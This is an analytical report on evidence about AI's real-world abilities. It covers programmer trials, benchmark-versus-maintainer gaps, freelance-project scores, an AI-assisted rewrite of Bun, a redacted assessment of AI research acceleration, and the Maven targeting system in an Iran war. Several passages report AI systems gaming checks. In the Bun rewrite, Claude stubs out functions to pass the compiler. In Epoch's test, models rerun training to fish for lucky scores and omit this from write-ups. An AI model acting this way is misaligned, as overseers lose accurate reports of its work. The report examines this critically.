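Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take an hour by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 15 minutes each. With AI, all ten take seven hours, a saving of 30 percent. If the programmer keeps two of the four jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining eight take 6.5 hours instead of eight, and the measured saving falls to 19 percent. If the programmer keeps out all four, the measured saving is zero.

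METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline to take part. Some participants started an AI agent on one job and worked on another while they waited, so they had trouble reporting how long each job took. One participant finished none of the jobs assigned by coin flip to be done without AI.

METR repeated its study of programmers but does not trust the resulting estimates. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstated the problem by reporting that METR could not repeat the study because programmers refused to take part.

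Programmers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them, since they can see when an agent finishes a long job. But the programmers in the first trial were also confident that AI helped, and it slowed them down by 19 percent. That figure is out of date as a description of AI at work, although no equally good measurement has replaced it.

Epoch AI used a method that does not require anyone to work without AI. It examined 7,524 contributor changes to Codex, OpenAI's public coding tool, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's output would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. That is well beyond anything in METR's trials, but three AI models estimated the hours, and Codex contributors are probably unusually good at using AI.

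### Fixes that pass the tests and fail the review

SWE-bench Verified judges repairs by automatic tests, but in a real project a maintainer decides whether to accept a repair. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 repairs by AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs and accepted only 68 percent, although their projects had adopted all of them years earlier. Reviewers evidently differ over details, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. A model scored 50 percent if maintainers accepted 34 percent of its repairs.

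Even with this allowance, about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests would have failed the review. A model that scored 60 percent on the benchmark would therefore have fixed about 30 percent of the bugs to the maintainers' satisfaction.

Many of the rejected repairs worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which makes code harder to change later. Others fixed the reported bug but broke something else. Some passed the tests without properly fixing the bug, because the tests checked only some of the cases in which it appeared. The repairs were small, and the human versions changed about 17 lines on average.

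The comparison put the models at one disadvantage, because they had a single attempt and could not respond to criticism as a human contributor normally would. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and its main improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality. Newer models may do considerably better.

METR also checked whether the gap was growing. The test scores rose faster than the maintainers' scores by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the uncertainty was large. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is good evidence that there was a gap in 2025, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

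### Whole projects for paying clients

Programming is a small part of the work that definitions of AGI cover. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI on complete freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis.

According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from professionals on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and three trained reviewers compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if at least two reviewers decide that a reasonable client would accept its work as equally good or better.

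The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Reviewers described some of the work as childlike, and other submissions included videos that stopped early, files that would not open, and a house that changed shape from one drawing to the next. Scores have since risen quickly, and the latest ones on the main Scale Labs leaderboard are more than eight times as high:

| System | Share of projects | Number out of 240 |
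|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.83% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |

Opus 5.5 leads Astra by one project, so the order of the top two is not meaningful. The rise since launch is much too large to be chance, although some of it comes from better conditions for the AI rather than better models. At launch, testers allowed $30 of computing per project. By the time they tested Fable 5, they allowed $150, provided more than 30 professional programs, and had a second AI criticize its drafts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The higher scores are still real, because a client would also want the AI to have those conditions.

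The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, also tried to replace the human reviewers with an AI judge. It calibrated the judge so that its scores for older models matched the human ones. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9 percent and Opus 4.8 18.8 percent, while the human reviewers gave them 6.25 and 8.33 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and show the client how it would look. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the model in design software to notice this.

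The AI judge did rank the systems in nearly the right order. Automatic scoring had a similar fault in METR's study of software repairs, where work that a careful reader would have rejected still scored well. Automatic scores are often reliable for telling which model is better, but they may greatly overstate how much of the work a model can do.

Longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's time horizon has no clear meaning for this mix of work.

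### A year's work in eleven days

Bun runs software written in JavaScript and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which automatically rejects many of the memory mistakes that had made Bun crash. Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate its 535,496 lines by hand, and they would have had to stop improving it in the meantime. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes doing it in 11 days in May with an early version of Claude Fable 5.

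Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on the other 1,445. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others, which saw only the result, looked for errors. Sumner monitored the work and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one point Claude was replacing difficult functions with empty ones to get code past the compiler. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

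Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a stake in the story. But the code is public, and Anthropic has put the new version into Claude Code, its programming tool. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, checked his copy of Claude Code and found signs of the new Bun in it.

Very few jobs can be checked as thoroughly as Bun's translation from Zig to Rust. Bun already had about 60,000 tests, which made more than a million separate checks on the translated program, and the old version showed how the new one should behave. Even so, 19 known mistakes got through, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one instruction ran in every version of the old program but disappeared from the released version of the new one.

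Paul Dix, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks critics make too much of the ready-made answer key. He argues that people who can give good directions and build a way to verify the work can now get AI to produce very complex software. That seems right, and it makes the ability to verify work more valuable. A military can write tests for payroll software or a program that routes supplies, but it would have a much harder time writing 60,000 tests for a plan to defend an island.

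The Bun case and the maintainers' rejections are compatible because the conditions differed. Bun had extensive tests, reviewers who looked for faults in every change, and an engineer who knew the program and could correct the process for days. The models in METR's study got one attempt at each bug and no feedback.

### Ability, reliability and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that such gaps are normal for a new technology. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish four stages that people often treat as one: developers improve a model, companies turn it into useful products, people learn to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own obstacles, and a better model directly removes only the obstacles in the first stage. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the last century,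 although everyone involved can see the problems this causes.

Reliability is one reason a capable model may not make a good product. A model that handles 90 percent of requests may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it issues refunds by itself and nobody can tell which tenth it will get wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on customer service and general office tasks. They ran every task five times and measured how far the results agreed:

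consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)²

*p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A model that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because both are predictable. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three in five give 0.04. The formula measures consistency separately from ability, so a weak model can score well.

Accuracy rose quickly over the two years, but an overall reliability score rose only a little. That score averages how consistent models are, how well their confidence predicts their errors, and how well they handle faults and rewordings. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules, but they still often got different results on repeated attempts, and some failed when a customer reworded a request.

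The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each. Models may be more consistent on programming, since Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at METR's tasks usually all succeeded or all failed. Still, the study's finding helps explain why programmers were among the first to adopt AI widely. They review its code before using it, so they can tolerate a tool that is sometimes wrong.

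Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) expect even programming to change more slowly than test scores suggest. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, they describe it as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI speeds up the middle, but people still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for delivering it. Suppose that deciding takes 30 percent of a project's time, writing the code 50 percent and delivering it 20 percent. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the project takes 55 percent of its former time, and if AI writes it a hundred times faster, 50.5 percent. A test that covered only the writing would show a tenfold improvement between those two models, but the client would hardly notice the difference.

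One reply is that better models will also take over the deciding and checking. On Bun, copies of Claude had already done most of the reviewing and helped write the rules for the translation. Many of the faults that reviewers found in AI's work, such as clumsy code and damaged files, also came from a lack of ability, which better models can fix. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario "AI 2027", bases his argument mainly on AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such a system would still face external obstacles that no change to its design could remove.

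Each side is right about some of the obstacles. Better models can write tidier code and check it more carefully, but they cannot remove the need for permission to see classified files or settle who is liable for a mistake. How much those outside obstacles slow things down is an empirical question. Programmers are a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor because, within a year of METR's first trial, many did not want to work without AI even when paid to.

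Their argument is also hard to test with benchmarks. They expect slow effects even if abilities improve quickly, and they write that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their view. This is consistent, but only evidence about AI in use could then show they were wrong. Their most definite prediction is that the world in 2027 will look much like the world in 2025.

### Whether the gap is closing

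A fixed delay, a closing gap and a lasting limit would look alike for the first year or two. Telling them apart requires measuring results in use repeatedly with the same method, as METR does with its tasks. The programmer trials do not provide this, because the people and jobs differed between the two. They do suggest that AI went from slowing experienced programmers down to helping them in about a year, which fits a delay better than a lasting limit. Naam's comparison of OpenAI's internal work with METR's tasks instead suggests a growing gap, but it covers only four months.

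The Remote Labor Index has the best record, with many models and human judges throughout. Its leading score rose by almost 19 percentage points in about a year, and another year at that pace would bring it to 40 percent. But test scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, as in the logistic curve that METR uses. The odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) rose about tenfold in the same year, from 1:39 to roughly 1:4, and another tenfold rise would bring the score to about 74 percent. We cannot tell from the existing scores which forecast is better, and changes in the testing conditions affect both.

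Even 74 percent on the index would leave out much of what freelancers do. The index has no projects that require talking to the client, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that its tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. They expect AI to become more useful as scores rise, but they do not think a high score would show that AI could do a whole job.

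## The speed of AI research at Anthropic: a measurement with its evidence withheld

The people who develop AI are among the programmers who now rely on it. If AI speeds up their research, better models will arrive sooner and may speed up the research again. The extreme case, in which AI develops its successors without human help, is usually called recursive self-improvement, according to the *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

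Many forecasts that AGI is near depend on this loop. Aschenbrenner's central claim was about models that can do an AI researcher's job, and Scott Alexander's argument rests mainly on AI that improves itself. A skeptic would therefore learn more from the speed of AI research than from most benchmark scores, but the companies hold nearly all the data on it.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

In August 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of that data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, until October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

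METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that a program or a language model can grade. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the conclusion.

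### A ratio of two slopes

The published calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR included models Anthropic had not released and dated them by when most of its employees got access. METR did not ask to try these models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

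After October 2025 the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15.

METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. The ratio also depends on how the index spaces its points. If a point near the top required half as much real improvement as one lower down, a rise from 15 to 29 points a year would mean that the pace of real improvement had barely changed. When METR varied its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

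The ratio also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look bigger. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

A single jump in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, could also explain the data from released models without any lasting change in pace. The newer unreleased models make that less plausible. But dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways, and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. The distinction would matter to a forecaster, because a jump adds to the score once while a steeper slope adds to it every year.

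Every version METR tried shows some acceleration, so progress on such tasks probably sped up. The published scores are much weaker evidence that the pace doubled.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. By this estimate, if Anthropic's pace had doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its old level without AI. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

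There is little public evidence of how much AI contributed to the speedup. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work.

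In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds the figure of 12 less absurd than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and has not seen the redacted evidence. At Aschenbrenner's rates, training compute and better algorithms each add half an order of magnitude a year to effective compute, for a total of one order of magnitude. If training compute keeps growing at that rate, algorithms must add one and a half orders of magnitude a year to bring the total to two, three times as much as before.

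Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and computing for experiments matter equally,

algorithmic progress = √(labor × research compute)

If research compute stays the same, tripling the pace of progress takes nine times as much labor. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times because both the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times.

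Cotra notes that this agrees well with the polls, but the agreement adds little support. METR calls the polls very loose evidence, and the programmers in its 2025 trial misjudged how much AI helped them.

The assumption about research compute matters more. If research compute had tripled, tripling the labor would be enough for a threefold speedup, since √(3 × 3) is 3. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's argument concerns research compute. Tadepalli estimates that counting it brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent.

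This also affects what the assessment shows about recursive self-improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons that Anthropic has roughly doubled its speed through extra labor without running short of computing power, which is evidence against some economists' prediction that such a shortage would prevent any large speedup. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic avoided the shortage partly by adding computers, and we still don't know how much AI labor could speed up research without them. Davidson thinks a shortage could still come later. He became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

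Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. Anthropic's records could show the actual growth, but the company treats information about compute as commercially sensitive.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. The findings did depend significantly on it. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

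According to METR, Anthropic did not want confidential details to help its competitors move faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had set out the general policy three weeks earlier. Because some information could help competitors or malicious users, the company shows it to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

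An outside reader is left with this:

| Claim | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's released models are improving | Yes, by testing them |
| Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | Partly, from METR's chart, but Anthropic supplied the scores of unreleased models |
| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | No, because Anthropic keeps the figures confidential |
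| AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration | No, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence |
| No obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration | No, because Anthropic removed the analysis |

METR writes that the public must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." It also discloses that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. These disclosures help readers decide whether to trust METR, but they don't replace the evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), an essay from six weeks before the assessment, argues more generally that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment.

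Anthropic's public risk report gave less detail than the private version about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In August, the public report said AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR told readers the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

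Anthropic reaches a threshold in its safety policy when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In the filing for its planned stock sale, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot tell whether the speedup has reached a factor of two, because the published ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9.

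The public version was more modest than the private one, whereas skeptics who compare AI with past defense programs expect insiders to exaggerate. The difference is evidence against hype, although a company might also understate its progress to avoid announcing that it has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy.

### Epoch AI's public test

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test that bears on the same question, and anyone can read its method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither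 GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced that method.

Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's figure would be 35 percent on a generous reading, but the lower figure accounts for how much its method slowed training. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances at a lucky score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up omitted them. A company that used such agents would have to check everything they reported.

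Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably trained on the paper but still did not match its result. Fable 5 also failed to match it when Epoch supplied the paper's text. Coming up with the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty.

This is one task, and the comparison is demanding because Epoch chose a paper describing an idea that worked, while many researchers try ideas that fail. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might also have fallen well short of its result.

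Epoch's result is compatible with METR's because Epoch tested whether AI could do a whole research project alone, while METR studied a company where people direct the work. Suppose one idea in fifty succeeds and a researcher can try five a month. A success comes about every ten months. If AI writes the code and the researcher can try ten ideas a month, a success comes about every five months, even if AI contributes no good ideas. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The company's unreleased models may also be better at research than the two that Epoch tested.

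Epoch's question is the stronger challenge to the claim that AGI is near. If AI only saves researchers time, they still have to choose what to try, and their judgment could come to limit the pace of research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers METR's central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

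### Commercial and military secrecy

The closest parallel in the older programs is the X-ray laser, whose test data were secret. Like the subcommittee that reviewed the laser, METR saw the decisive evidence but could publish little more than a conclusion. Anthropic withheld its research data to keep other developers from catching up, much as governments classify weapons data to keep an enemy from doing so.

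However, Anthropic sells its models and outsiders test them within days, whereas nobody outside the government could buy an X-ray laser and measure its brightness. For METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues used only public models and found rapid improvement on skills relevant to AI research. If Anthropic's pace has really doubled, its later products should show it, and customers and competitors will notice if they don't.

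Testing the products cannot show why they improved, and it shows their progress late. Mowshowitz writes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A laboratory that kept its best models for its own research could advance well beyond what the public can measure.

METR could also say openly that evidence was missing, whereas the Pentagon left it to auditors to reveal that the target in the 1984 interceptor test had been enhanced.

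But those auditors worked for Congress, which paid for the program and could demand answers. METR was at Anthropic by invitation, and the company could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR notes that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read what was redacted.

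## Maven in the 2026 Iran war: counting targets and judging results

Congress funds the Maven Smart System, the American military's main AI software for finding and choosing targets, and so has a stronger claim to evidence about it. The United States relied on Maven in the air campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Officials soon announced how many targets American forces had struck, but they have released much less about whether those were the right targets or what the strikes achieved.

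### From sensor data to a strike order

Project Maven started in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew the next year after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, the process runs roughly like this:

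1. Maven gathers satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and mark each possible target with a yellow box.
3. Analysts check the label, and a user selects the target.
4. The software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, using limits such as distance, fuel and time.
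5. A person chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the sensors.

Fixed sites usually reach the map from lists instead. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the United States has compiled these lists over decades. Military lawyers examine them, and reviewers check each site again in the last day or two before a strike. Maven can also recommend which sites to attack.

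Anthropic's language model Claude, which was added to the system in late 2024, answers questions in ordinary language, summarizes documents and looks for patterns in the thousands of objects that the vision models detect. Accounts of its importance differ. Albergotti describes it mainly as a tool for reading documents quickly. But Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could use it to list targets of one kind, such as missile batteries, rank them by importance, and draw up new lists from damage reports within minutes. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, likewise say it helped generate and rank the first day's targets.

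Claude is the only part of Maven that resembles the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's chart. The vision models that produce the yellow boxes are narrow systems, so their success or failure is little evidence about AGI.

### What 1,000 targets in a day measures

Accounts of Maven's success most often cite the more than 1,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 24 hours. Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, called the assault nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

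Those two comparisons are hard to reconcile. If American forces managed about half as much in 2003 without Maven, the software can't have raised the possible pace tenfold, unless CSIS is using a different baseline.

The evidence that Maven saves labor is better. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 targeting cell in Iraq, which had more than 2,000, although an exercise is easier than a war.

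The pace of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range, how well the enemy defends itself, and how many targets planners have ready. Over the 38-day campaign, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day, a third of the first day's total. Planners had probably done much of the work for the first day's strikes before the war began.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave Congress more figures in May. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, wrote that the war was proving the power of AI in combat. A Pentagon spokesperson gave others to the reporters of Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Together, the official figures look like this:

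| Published figure | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Targets struck in the first 24 hours | more than 1,000 | Pace |
| Targets struck in 38 days | more than 13,000 | Volume |
| Time to coordinate targeting in the region | from weeks to hours | Speed |
| Maven users | more than 50,000 | Adoption |
| Peak daily use of language models | about 20 billion tokens, up 4,425 percent | Activity |

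None of these is a measure of accuracy. Stanley wrote that "the question now is not whether it works", but gave no error rate. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what this activity had produced in Iran.

The figures also do not measure the effect on the war. Klare reports the White House's count of 1,500 air defense targets, 1,450 industrial targets and more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites. Fifteen hundred air defense targets might be most of what Iran had or a small part of it. Judging the effect requires knowing how many targets there were at the start, how many stopped working, and how quickly Iran replaced them.

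A force that picks targets ten times faster will also use up its missiles sooner, so munitions supply can limit a faster targeting system. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that by September the military was also using Maven for logistics and budgeting, and that Stanley said the war had shown planners needed a better 90-day picture of their munitions.

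### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A United Nations fact-finding mission gave the same totals and attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

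The building had once been part of a neighboring Revolutionary Guard base, but satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base by 2016. Video from the day of the strike shows a Tomahawk missile hitting the base, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. This is strong evidence that the United States was responsible, but by the summer its government had not formally accepted responsibility and had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base.

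The reason for the mistake is much less certain, because nearly everything known about it comes from anonymous sources. In March, people briefed on a preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials also told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources agreed and blamed human analysts. He argued that AI might have prevented the strike, since comparing old and new satellite images, or even searching the internet, would have revealed the school.

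Later reports were less favorable to both the officials and the software. In July, CNN's sources said officials had bypassed the targeting software's repeated warnings that their intelligence was years out of date. They did so for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September, people involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

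Some analysts had noticed the changes at the site. Bloomberg found that nobody entered them in the main targeting database, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst's note about the school was in a separate system that did not share its data.

All these accounts include an outdated record, but they differ over whether Maven made the error worse. Both sides could be partly right. Software that ranks targets from a faulty database will recommend faulty targets, even if it works as designed. Officers working by hand from the same database might also have attacked the school, but with more time, someone might have checked the record.

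The amount of time the reviewers had is not public. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. If 20 people had divided the work, each could have spent 29 minutes on a target. Many of the targets had also been on file for years.

The companies have said little. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. Central Command declined to discuss AI's role with The Washington Post (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a person made the final decision. That is probably true, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise, but it doesn't answer critics' main concern, automation bias, because people can accept a machine's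 suggestion without checking it only if they are the ones making the decision.

The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say he submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. In July the Associated Press (2026) quoted an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the strike had hit a school. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials meant to wait until after the midterm elections. The elections were on November 3, and Newsweek reported that the findings were still secret on November 26.

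Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is a reasonable response to this kind of mistake, since a program that compared every target with public maps could have flagged the school for a person to examine. But officers reportedly bypassed the warnings they already had, and another warning would help only if they acted on it.

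### Old accuracy figures

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats. Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have changed since then, and CSIS writes that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically. Neither Stanley's testimony nor the figures the Pentagon gave Breaking Defense include a newer accuracy figure.

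Even a current accuracy percentage could mislead, because real targets are usually rare among the things a sensor can see. Suppose a model examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It draws yellow boxes around 90 of the launchers and, by mistake, around 1 percent of the other 9,900 vehicles, or 99. The model classified almost 99 percent of the vehicles correctly, yet 99 of its 189 boxes are wrong. An analyst needs to know how many boxes are wrong, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

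Recognizing an object also doesn't establish whether it is a lawful target. A vision model could correctly identify a two-story building without detecting that children were inside. The Minab mistake, as officials have described it, was in judging whether the target was lawful, so better object recognition alone might not have prevented it.

The war could provide much better evidence than any earlier test. If one strike in a thousand hit the wrong place, 13,000 targets would include about 13 such mistakes. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in a thousand, investigators would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen strikes and find no mistakes. The campaign was large enough for that, but investigators would have to establish what each strike hit. Auditors who studied the 1991 Gulf War found that the military had often not collected the records needed to do this.

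### Who tests military AI

In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to judge independently whether new weapons work. Lawmakers had decided they needed an outside opinion after weapons failed in combat or embarrassed the Army.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by more than half in May 2025. The office then removed 99 programs from its oversight list, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO. A later Government Accountability Office report, summarized by Legis1, found that staff cuts and other changes had affected oversight of 173 weapons programs.

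DOT&E still reports publicly on its work each year, but its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, five months before the war.

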